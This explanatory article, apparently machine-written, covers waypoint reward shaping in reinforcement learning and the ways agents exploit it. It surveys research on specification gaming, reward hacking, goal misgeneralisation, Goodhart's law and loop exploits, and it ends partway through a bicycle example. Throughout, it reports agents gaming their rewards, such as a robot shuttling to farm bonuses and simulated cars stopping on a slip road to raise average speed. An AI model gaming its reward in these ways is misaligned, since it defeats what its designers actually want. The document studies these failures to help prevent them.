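# Waypoint rewards and how agents exploit them

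## Rewards, waypoints and distance

A reinforcement learning agent receives a waypoint reward during training when it gets closer to, or reaches, an intermediate point on the way to its goal. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. The reward for finishing the task often comes too rarely for the agent to learn from it. Waypoint rewards are a simple remedy, but agents sometimes find ways to collect them without finishing the task.

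### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. Its designer wants it in cell 10. The waypoint is cell 5, halfway along.

The *state* is whatever about the present situation affects what happens next, which here is just the cell number. The robot has two *actions*, left and right. Each moves it one cell, except that going left from cell 0 leaves it in place because of the wall. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin in every cell". After each action the environment returns a *reward*, which is a single number. An *episode* is one run, from the start until the robot reaches cell 10 or time runs out.

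What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose that arriving in cell 10 earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. A robot that goes straight there gets its reward on the tenth step, for a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. One that takes twenty steps gets 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. So discounting favours the quicker route even though the reward doesn't depend on speed. With γ at 1, the two robots would get the same return. An *optimal* policy is one whose average return no other policy beats, and in this corridor that means always going right.

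### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

The reward just described is *sparse*, meaning the robot gets it only when it completes the task. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) write the general version as 1 if the agent is within some small distance δ of the goal and 0 otherwise. A designer only has to know what success looks like to use this reward, but they point out that it is hard to learn from in a practical amount of time.

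The difficulty arises early in training, when the robot still acts more or less at random. A typical learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than usual, so when every episode returns 0, it has no differences in reward to learn from. In the corridor, a robot that chooses its direction by coin toss needs 110 steps on average to reach cell 10, while a direct walk takes 10. If the designer ends each episode after 20 steps, the robot reaches cell 10 in about 4% of episodes.

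That is still workable, because the corridor is short and a step left moves the robot back only one cell. With the goal at cell 100, the average rises to 10,100 steps. If the goal is at cell 10 but any step left sends the robot all the way back to cell 0, a robot moving at random needs ten steps right in a row, which takes 2,046 steps on average. With the goal at cell 20, it takes about 2.1 million. Many physical tasks are closer to this harsher corridor. In *Robust Brachiation on a Life-Sized Dual-Arm Robot Using Waypoint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Iwata, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to swing along monkey bars, where a failed grip makes the robot fall and ends the episode.

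An agent can still learn from a sparse reward. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to bring a crystal into a target orientation and received 100 points for reaching it. One version of the training also rewarded the direction and size of each move. The other subtracted one point per step and gave no such guidance. Across five training runs, the unguided agent learned more slowly but performed just as well by the end. Guidance matters more when random behaviour would rarely reach the goal.

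### Four forms of waypoint reward

A task reward with this kind of guidance added is called a *shaped* reward. There are four basic ways to shape a reward with waypoints. The robot's distance from the waypoint is d cells, so d is 2 in cell 3, 1 in cell 4 and 0 in cell 5. The table gives the waypoint part of the reward for a step forward, a step back, and the step that reaches the waypoint, with an arbitrary arrival bonus of 10.

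| Form | Pays | Forward, 3 to 4 | Back, 4 to 3 | Arriving, 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | −d after the step | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| One-sided progress | the drop in d, never less than 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Signed progress | the drop in d, negative if d grew | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Arrival bonus, once-only | a fixed sum for the first arrival | 0 | 0 | +10, then 0 on later arrivals |
| Arrival bonus, repeatable | a fixed sum for every arrival | 0 | 0 | +10 each time |

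A **closeness reward** depends only on where the robot is. Trott and colleagues observe that it requires no extra knowledge of the task, since the distance used to test for success can also serve as the reward. In most of their experiments the agent received it once, based on where the episode ended, whereas the corridor version gives it at every step. Some designers prefer positive numbers. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025), which deals with training navigation models, uses 1 − tanh(d/σ), which equals 1 at the target and falls towards 0 far away, with σ setting how fast it falls. With σ at 2, and distance measured in corridor cells, the reward is 0.54 in cell 4 and 0.24 in cell 3. Both formulas rank the cells in the same order, but −d gives a negative reward for every step short of the waypoint, while the tanh formula gives a positive one.

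The two **progress rewards** look only at the change since the last step, and they differ only in how they treat a step away from the goal. MineRL, a set of training environments built on the video game Minecraft, has a navigation task in both a sparse and a signed version. As MineRL's *General Information* describes it, the agent must find a block near a spot 64 metres away. The sparse version gives a reward of 100 for reaching the block and nothing else. The signed version adds a reward at every tick of the game for how much closer the agent has come, which is negative if the agent has moved away. *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Mari, Nawaf and Drap, 2025) uses a one-sided reward for an underwater robot that must cross a stretch of water with about ten obstacles. The robot earns a reward on any step that takes it further across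 and exactly 0 on any other step.

An **arrival bonus** pays nothing between waypoints. Mari and colleagues add one at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way across. The waypoints need not be places, either. In MineRL's diamond task they are the things a player has to obtain on the way to a diamond, beginning with 1 point for a log and 2 for planks and rising to 128 for an iron ingot, 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond itself. One version pays for each item once per episode, and there everything before the diamond adds up to 547 points, a little over half of what the diamond is worth. The other version pays the same amounts every time the agent obtains an item. (MineRL calls the once-only version "sparse", which is a looser use of the word: it pays for eleven kinds of item before the task is complete.)

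Designers often mix the forms. Iwata and colleagues set five waypoints for the robot's free hand, which trace a path off the old bar, underneath it, and over the top of the next one. Their reward has three waypoint terms:

- a position term, for where the hand is now, with a weight of 0.64
- a signed progress term, with a weight of 4
- an arrival bonus, with a weight of 10

They measure distance as a fraction of the gap between one waypoint and the next, and cap the progress in any single step at a tenth of that gap in either direction. A clean move across one gap therefore earns just under 4 in progress and then 10 for arriving. The target then switches to the next waypoint and the measurement restarts, as it would in the corridor if the designer replaced cell 5 with cell 10 once the robot had reached it. When they tried the terms separately and in combination, only combinations that included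 the arrival bonus produced swinging. They used these weights for the first 4,000 rounds of training, then dropped the bonus for the remaining 9,000 and let other terms dominate, chiefly the number of bars reached and the steadiness of the swing.

### What counts as distance

In a straight corridor, the *straight-line* distance to the goal equals the distance *along the path*. If the corridor bends into a U, so that cell 10 lies two cell-widths from cell 0 on the far side of a wall, the straight-line distance from start to goal is 2, while the path distance is still 10. A correct first step, from cell 0 to cell 1, shortens the path distance to 9 but increases the straight-line distance to about 2.2. A signed progress reward for that step would be positive if it used path distance and negative if it used straight-line distance.

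Straight-line distance can be calculated from two sets of coordinates, but path distance, or geodesic distance, also requires a map, which is usually available in simulation. In *Think before Go* (2026), robots must find the spot where a given photograph was taken. The reward at each step is the reduction in geodesic distance minus a small fixed penalty. Within a metre of the goal, the robot is also rewarded for reducing the angle between its current view and the correct one.

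Distance can also be measured in *time*, as the number of steps the agent still needs. If the corridor robot has to spend one step turning round before it can go back, the cell behind it is one cell away but two steps away. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of reward design, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe methods that train a network to estimate this number from experience. They consider it the better-grounded signal because it reflects what the agent can actually do from where it is. The survey also covers distances between learned summaries of states, which help when the state is something like a camera image.

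In many tasks, physical distance is not a useful measure of progress. For a robot folding a shirt, the natural counterpart is an estimate of how much of the job is done. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model to produce such an estimate, p, while a robot works, and adds β(γp′ − p) to the task reward, where p′ is the estimate one step later and β sets the strength. This is signed progress with a discount factor, γ, a form known as potential-based shaping. With β at 1 and γ at 0.99, a step that raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.095 to the reward, and a step that undoes it subtracts 0.104. The scheme depends on the estimate falling when the robot loses ground, for example by dropping what it had picked up. If the model missed the drop, the robot would keep the reward for progress it had lost.

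### The reward in training and the score that matters

The designer wants the robot to end up in cell 10, and the rewards around cell 5 stand in for that goal during training. A reward that stands in for something else is a *proxy reward*, and the learning algorithm works only with this proxy. The *true return* is the score on what the designer actually wants. In the corridor, it could be 1 for an episode that ends in cell 10 and 0 for any other.

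*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments, each a grid of at most ten cells by ten, with a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function that it does not. In one environment, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses a point for each step, and a box blocks its way. The agent can take a shorter route that pushes the box somewhere it cannot be moved back from, or a longer route that leaves the box retrievable. The reward function ignores the box, but the performance function subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. An agent can therefore learn to maximize its reward and still score lower on performance, which is what its designers care about.

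Outside such test environments, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, there is rarely an explicit performance function. It exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, so experimenters use something they can count. Over 7,020 rounds of training, Mari and colleagues tracked the return, which averaged 12.77, and the share of episodes in which the robot reached the exit without a collision, which averaged 73%. The success rate can't be worked out from the return, because the return combines progress, milestone bonuses, penalties and the final prize. In a separate test of 100 episodes, the trained robot got through 55% of the time, against 8% for a conventional route planner. Iwata and colleagues count the bars their robot reaches, and the best version of their position term brought the average to 2.6. The robot also earns reward for each bar during training, so the count is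 not hidden in the way a gridworld's performance function is, but it does exclude the rewards for passing waypoints.

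## What it means to optimise the proxy instead of the goal

A trained agent can miss its designer's goal for quite different reasons, and researchers use three overlapping terms for them.

**Specification gaming** is the broadest of these terms. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without producing the intended outcome. In one of their examples, designers wanted an agent to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent flipped the red brick over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. **Reward hacking** is specification gaming where the specification is a reward function. The agent gains proxy reward without raising the true return, and may lower it. In **goal misgeneralisation**, by contrast, the training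 reward is correct, but the agent learns to pursue a different goal that earned the same reward during training.

People often confuse both problems with a third, more ordinary one, in which the agent stops improving before it has found the best policy.

### Three ways to miss cell 10

The corridor robot can fail in each of these ways. Episodes last at most 20 steps, there is no discounting, and reaching cell 10 earns a reward of 1.

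Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 10 for every arrival in cell 5. A robot that walks straight to cell 10 collects one bonus and the final reward, for a return of 11. A robot that shuttles between cells 4 and 5 arrives in cell 5 on steps 5, 7, 9 and so on up to 19, for eight arrivals and a return of 80. No policy scores higher, so a learning algorithm that finds this one has fully optimised the reward it was given, even though the policy's true return is 0.

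Now suppose the designer gives the bonus only once, but in the harsher corridor, where the goal is cell 20 and any step left sends the robot back to cell 0. The best policy is to reach the goal, for a return of 11. The robot soon learns to reach cell 5, for a return of 10. To earn the last point, it must then go right fifteen more times in a row. If it is still choosing left or right with equal probability there, it does so in one episode out of 32,768. In all the others it gets 10 whatever it does after cell 5, so it has nothing to learn from. A reward based on distance measured through a wall can stall learning even more, because the first correct steps reduce the robot's reward and it settles into a local optimum.

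In the third failure, the designer drops the waypoint and gives the robot a reward of 1 for reaching a lit cell that it can see. The robot starts in cell 5, and the lit cell is always cell 10 during training, so the robot learns to go right. When the designer lights cell 0 instead, the robot still goes right and stands against the far wall, even though the reward function is correct both before and after the change.

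| What went wrong | What the robot does | Its return | Return for going to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward has the wrong best policy | Shuttles between cells 4 and 5 | 80 | 11 |
| Learning stalled | Reaches cell 5, then wanders | 10 | 11 |
| The robot learned the wrong goal | Walks away from the lit cell | 0 | 1 |

Using the last two columns, a designer can diagnose a failure by working out what the intended behaviour would have earned. If it would have earned less than the robot did, the reward is at fault, and longer training or a better algorithm will not help. If it would have earned more, the reward may be fine. A stalled robot falls short during training, and better exploration could help it. A robot with the wrong goal earns the full reward in training and fails only when something changes, so it needs more varied training.

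The shuttling robot does exactly what its designer rewarded, so some people would not call it a failure. Krakovna and colleagues agree when the purpose is to compare learning algorithms. A researcher who uses a video game for this wants to know which algorithm gets the most reward, and an agent that finds a loophole is a good sign. But if someone wants the bricks stacked, the robot has not done the job. In that case, Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, so somebody still has to fix the specification. This becomes more pressing as algorithms improve, because a strong one may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would have missed. The same search also produces welcome surprises, such as move 37 in the second match game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, with which AlphaGo astonished experts. Krakovna and colleagues place such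 moves and the flipped brick on one spectrum, and say they have no objective way to tell the two apart.

The objection applies only to the first row of the table. In the other two rows, the robot fails to get reward that was available.

### The agent that followed the wrong partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the third failure by how a trained system behaves in a new setting. The system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Without that tuning, its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. The definition makes no assumption about whether the system represents a goal internally.

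In a 2022 experiment, an agent in a simulated world 32 metres square, full of obstacles, had to visit five waypoints, marked by coloured spheres, in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for entering the correct next sphere and lost reward for entering a wrong one. It didn't know the order at the start, but in training it often had a pre-programmed partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The partner sometimes vanished partway through an episode, and the agent learned to follow it and then remember the order. The agent received no reward for following, although its training included a side task of predicting where the partner was.

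Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere next, and ran 100 random seeds with each type of partner. The agent followed the bad partner from sphere to sphere, repeatedly losing reward, and scored far below a random policy, which usually scores 0 or 1. It received its past reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. It also still steered around obstacles just as well. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a loss of capability rather than a wrong goal. That failure did less damage because a stuck agent doesn't collect penalties.

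Visiting the spheres in order and following the partner had earned the same reward in training, so the reward alone could not favour one over the other. In the same way, an agent can learn to treat an intermediate object as a goal, even if the designer never rewards it. In another experiment, an agent on a 14-by-14 grid gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but an agent holding one destroyed any monster it met. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, learned to gather shields. In 200-step tests, they kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the problem.

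More variety in training also worked in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin normally sits at the far right of the level. Agents trained on the normal game ran to the end of the level and mostly ignored a coin placed in the middle. When training placed the coin at random within the last 20% of the level, agents learned to go for it wherever it was. But designers have to guess beforehand which features to vary, and this gets harder as tasks become more realistic. *Goal Misgeneralization* also does not establish how common the problem is, since Shah and colleagues built many of their examples to demonstrate it.

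Making the agent more competent does not reliably fix the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead using a model of its surroundings and a biased estimate of reward. A better model of the surroundings would help it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a faulty reward and a wrongly learned goal can occur together. The shuttling robot would be an example if the designer moved the repeatable bonus to cell 7 and the robot kept shuttling around cell 5.

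### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In the corridor with the repeatable bonus, a robot that tosses a coin at every step arrives in cell 5 about once per episode and reaches cell 10 in about 4% of episodes. Its proxy return averages about 10 and its true return 0.04. Suppose training first turns it into a robot that walks straight to cell 10, which raises the proxy return to 11 and the true return to 1. Further training turns it into one that shuttles, which raises the proxy return to 80 but drops the true return to 0. A designer who stopped training after the first change would be pleased with the reward function, because both returns had risen.

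*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a measure (M) and a goal (G) can break.

The *regressional* variant arises with any imperfect measure, M = G + noise, because choosing the highest M also selects for noise that happens to be high. Suppose a designer ranks many trained policies with a model that estimates how much of the task each one completes. True completion averages 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the model's errors also have a standard deviation of 10 points, and both follow a normal distribution. Policies that score 70% then complete 60% on average. The policy with the highest score is still the best one to choose, but a designer who expects it to perform as well as its score will be disappointed. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this unavoidable error is arguably not what the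 law is about, since the law concerns things going unexpectedly wrong.

How much it matters depends on how often large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. A progress estimator that is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong is therefore more dangerous than one that is always slightly wrong.

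In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the system outside the range where anyone observed the relationship between proxy and goal. Among coin-tossing robots, arrivals in cell 5 are a good sign, because every robot must pass through it to reach cell 10. But a robot that arrives seven times has used at least 17 of its 20 steps and can no longer reach cell 10. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a change of regime. They also describe a subtler version, in which the measure was always too simple but its error was small in the range first observed. A completion estimator fitted to clumsy early attempts could fail this way on faster, smoother ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate.

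The *causal* variant comes from acting on the measure directly. Robots that reach cell 5 quickly also tend to reach cell 10, because both depend on having learned to go right. If the designer speeds up arrivals by starting every robot in cell 4, an early arrival no longer shows that a robot has learned to go right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with language models, in which long answers may tend to be good because both length and quality result from having a lot of information to convey. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better.

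In the *adversarial* variant, somebody else's behaviour breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly legendary) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money. Similarly, a contractor paid for each robot that passes cell 5 could deliver robots that do only that. They also include agents that respond to an incentive by influencing the measure in a way its designer overlooked, such as a robot that can set off the sensor in cell 5 from next door. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and describes the models in its 2022 experiments as too weak to do so.

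These variants often occur together, and the labels don't say how much optimisation a given waypoint reward can stand.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that a designer could optimise with no risk at all. They write J(π) for the average return of policy π. Two reward functions are **hackable**, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

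J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another would raise the return under one function and lower it under the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two reward functions are unhackable.

This standard is demanding. In the original corridor, with the goal in cell 10, a once-only bonus of 10 fails it even though the bonus leads to the right best policy. Robot A shuttles between cells 4 and 5, for a proxy return of 10 and a true return of 0. Robot B tosses a coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to walk to cell 10 or stay in cell 0, so its proxy return averages 5.5 and its true return averages 0.5. Replacing B with A therefore raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

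The general argument is similar. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant across policies, they share a best policy and a worst policy. Mixing these two policies by a weighted coin toss gives a scale from worst to best, and each reward function places every other policy somewhere on that scale. In the corridor, robot A is at 0 under the true reward, the same as doing nothing, and at 10/11 under the proxy. Any mixture between those positions scores higher than A on the true reward and lower on the proxy, and robot B is the mixture at one half. To avoid such a conflict, every policy must have the same position under both reward functions, which means they rank all policies identically.

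Policies that toss one coin at the start are a special case, because they have to remember the result. Skalse and colleagues extend the proof to policies that look only at the current state. They use the fact that a policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Their theorem covers any set of policies that has some volume, meaning that it contains every small variation on at least one policy. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies close to the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, since those sets have volume too. Potential-based shaping can be unhackable because, under the right conditions, it doesn't change the ranking.

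The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The result also changes if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Other unhackable proxies then always exist, provided at least two policies on the list behave differently. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, even though cleaning two rooms is worth twice as much. Roughly, a designer may leave details out as long as together they matter less than any single detail that stays in. By that standard, rewarding three small waypoints in place of one large goal is risky, because the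 omitted goal matters more than each waypoint.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of policies as evidence of hackability even if no training run would ever reach them. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, scoring poorly on dishes but earning an excellent true return, but nobody needs to guard against that. They also stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

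### Sudden drops as agents improve

How often does a hackable proxy actually go wrong? Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They sorted the faults into three types, all of which a waypoint reward can have:

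- the wrong weights, like an arrival bonus that is too large beside the final reward
- the wrong concept, like straight-line distance in place of path distance
- too narrow a scope, like a reward that covers only the first half of the corridor

They then varied how capable the agents were, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true return fell with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those five it fell suddenly, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

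One of the four involved cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. The many cars on the motorway went faster, so the average speed rose, but the people in the stopped cars never got to work. A designer who had tested only the smaller agents would have seen nothing wrong with the proxy.

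Training time and precision of control mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, longer training raised both the proxy and true returns at first, but then lowered the true return. In the traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration reduced the true return but left the proxy return about the same.

A proxy can correlate strongly with the true return and still be hacked, so checking the correlation won't reliably catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation in four cases, using 30 runs of each agent, and found it was positive in three. The correlation was lower after training than near the start, but still high. They also tried to detect hacking by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of their three detectors scored under 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

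Four of the nine proxies caused no drop. One rewarded a Riverraid pilot for staying alive and not shooting. Agents with larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and so raised the game score, which was the true objective. Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane safe by holding it still at the start of the level. The nine proxies are not a random sample of what designers write, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often hacking occurs in general.

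### A definition based on correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe a designer who pictures an ordinary range of behaviour and picks a reward that goes with success within it. They represent that range by a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A reward is a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above 0 across the states and actions that the base policy visits. **Reward hacking** occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

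This definition excludes two cases that a looser one might count as hacking. One is optimising the exact opposite of the true reward, which nobody would have taken for a proxy. The other is a mediocre result that still beats the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition, which it describes as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and proves that its corrected rewards are not hackable in this sense.

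In the corridor, the natural base policy is the coin toss, which has a true return of 0.04. The shuttling robot's true return is 0, which is lower, so it is hacking. But the repeatable bonus only just qualifies as a proxy, because the correlation compares the two rewards step by step, and the bonus and the final reward never fall on the same step. With a bonus of 10, the correlation r is about 0.01. With a bonus above about 20, r is negative and the bonus would no longer count as a proxy. Waypoint rewards are meant to reward steps that the task reward does not, so this kind of correlation will tend to be weak when the true reward is sparse.

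That matters for the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues derive. For any policy that takes only actions the base policy sometimes takes, in states it sometimes visits,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies divide their time among states and actions. If the bracket is positive, the true return must have risen. But the proxy gain can never be larger than √χ². With r at 0.9, the subtracted term is 0.44 × √χ², so any proxy gain above that makes the bracket positive. With r at 0.01, the subtracted term is almost equal to √χ², so almost no policy can make the bracket positive.

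The formula suggests training on the proxy with a penalty for straying from the base policy's usual states and actions. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in three environments adapted from work by Pan and colleagues, in a chatbot, and in a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. In the gridworld, the robot could also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs.

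| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

Agents trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every environment. Adding a penalty for departing from the base policy made them do better than it in all of them, though only slightly in the pandemic simulation. These results use the best penalty strength for each environment, which a designer couldn't identify without measuring the true reward, although the penalty also worked over a fairly wide range of strengths. For waypoint rewards, the penalty's main limitation is that it relies on the base policy. Designers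 add waypoints because the agent can't yet do the task, and staying close to a random policy does little to help a robot learn to walk.

### Why the true return rises before it falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true return. They generated grids, trees and random environments, drew pairs of random reward functions, and blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies closer to or further from the true reward. As they optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, the true return peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on their use of random rewards, which were not designed to guide an agent.

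They explain the drop geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. This list of frequencies is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Optimising the proxy means moving the point as far as possible in the proxy's direction without leaving the solid.

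The true reward has a direction too. If the angle between the two is under 90 degrees, movement through the interior at first raises both returns. Eventually the point hits a face and slides along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy return, which may lower the true return. Each new face changes the direction again, so the true return could start falling at any of them. This risk is lower when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

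This leads to a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. At each training step, the designer divides the rise in the proxy return by the distance the point has moved. This rate is highest when the point moves straight in the proxy's direction, and it falls as the point slides along faces that turn it further from that direction. The designer stops training when the rate drops below sin θ times that maximum, which is half the maximum if θ is 30 degrees. If training continued, the return would start to fall under at least one reward function within θ of the proxy, and the designer can't rule out that this is the true reward.

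In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop every time, but the average loss ranged from 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. The rule stops training as soon as a single candidate for the true reward would fall, even when most of the others would have kept rising. The losses were smaller when θ was small.

The guarantee holds only if θ is at least as large as the real angle. If the designer sets it too low, the drop can be as bad as with no rule at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expensive measurements of the true reward, such as expert judgements. The method also requires an estimate of how often the agent takes each action in each state, which is easy to get in a corridor but resource-intensive or noisy in a large environment. Because stopping early can yield less true return than ordinary training, they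 recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

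## Loops that collect the same reward again

The robot that shuttles between cells 4 and 5 earns 80 because it can collect the bonus in cell 5, step away, and collect it again. Many other waypoint rewards allow the same trick. It requires a *loop*, a series of moves that returns the agent and everything around it to their starting state. If the rewards along the loop add up to more than zero, the agent can repeat it for the same amount as often as time allows. The reward for the task itself comes only once, and reaching the goal usually ends the episode, so an agent can sometimes earn more by circling than by finishing.

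The surroundings also have to return to their old state. A one-time bonus doesn't create a loop, because it is gone after the first visit.

### When circling beats finishing

A one-sided progress reward allows a loop of just two steps. Suppose the designer of the corridor gives +1 for each step towards cell 10, nothing for a step back, and a final reward of 1. A robot that steps forward and then back returns to the same cell with an extra point, and it gains another each time it repeats the two steps. A signed reward would take away that point on the step back.

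Walking straight to the goal earns 10 points for progress and 1 for the final reward, or 11 in total. Moving back and forth between cells 0 and 1 earns half a point per step, which adds up to more than the direct walk in any episode longer than 22 steps and reaches 50 points in a 100-step episode. Without discounting, the same calculation works for any loop. If one round takes n steps and earns L, and going straight to the goal earns F, looping earns more once the episode lasts longer than about nF/L steps.

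A robot that can keep track of time can collect repeated rewards and still complete the task. In a 20-step episode, the highest possible return in this corridor is 16. The robot gets it by moving forward fifteen times and back five times, reaching the goal in cell 10 on the last step. A robot with one fixed move for each cell can't time its arrival. It does best by shuttling near the goal, for example between cells 8 and 9, for a return of 14.

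Discounting makes a loop less attractive, since later rounds count for less. The robot has most reason to turn back in cell 9, where one more step would end its income. If it steps into cell 10, it earns 1 for progress plus the final reward, R. If it shuttles between cells 8 and 9 for ever instead, it earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is worth

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

With γ at 0.9, this comes to about 4.7, so finishing is worth more than looping if R is above 3.7. With γ at 0.99, R has to be above 48.7, and with γ at 0.999, above 498.7. A designer can therefore make finishing the better choice with a large final reward, but the reward needed rises steeply as γ approaches 1. Long tasks, where designers most want waypoints, also need a high γ, because otherwise the distant goal hardly counts.

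With no discounting and no time limit, no final reward is large enough to stop an agent from repeating a loop that gains reward. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle on a short path to a goal worth 100 points, where each move that doesn't reach the goal loses 1. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. The bicycle gains a point every time it goes forward and back, so it always earns more by doing this once more before finishing.

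A penalty on every step can cancel the reward from looping. If each step in the corridor carries a penalty of c, going forward and back earns 1 − 2c, which is zero when c is 0.5. A step forward then earns 0.5 and a step back loses 0.5, which is the signed progress reward at half its size. Potential-based shaping extends this cancellation to every loop in an environment.

### The bicycle that circled its starting point

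A simulated bicycle got caught in a loop of this kind in 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. Randløv (1998), in the Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, describes the balancing half of the problem. The agent sensed the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the position and turning speed of the handlebars, and it could twist the handlebars and shift its weight. After each fall, the simulation put the bicycle back at its starting point. The agent never rode further than 7 metres in its first 151 attempts, and agents fell about 500 times on average before they could balance.

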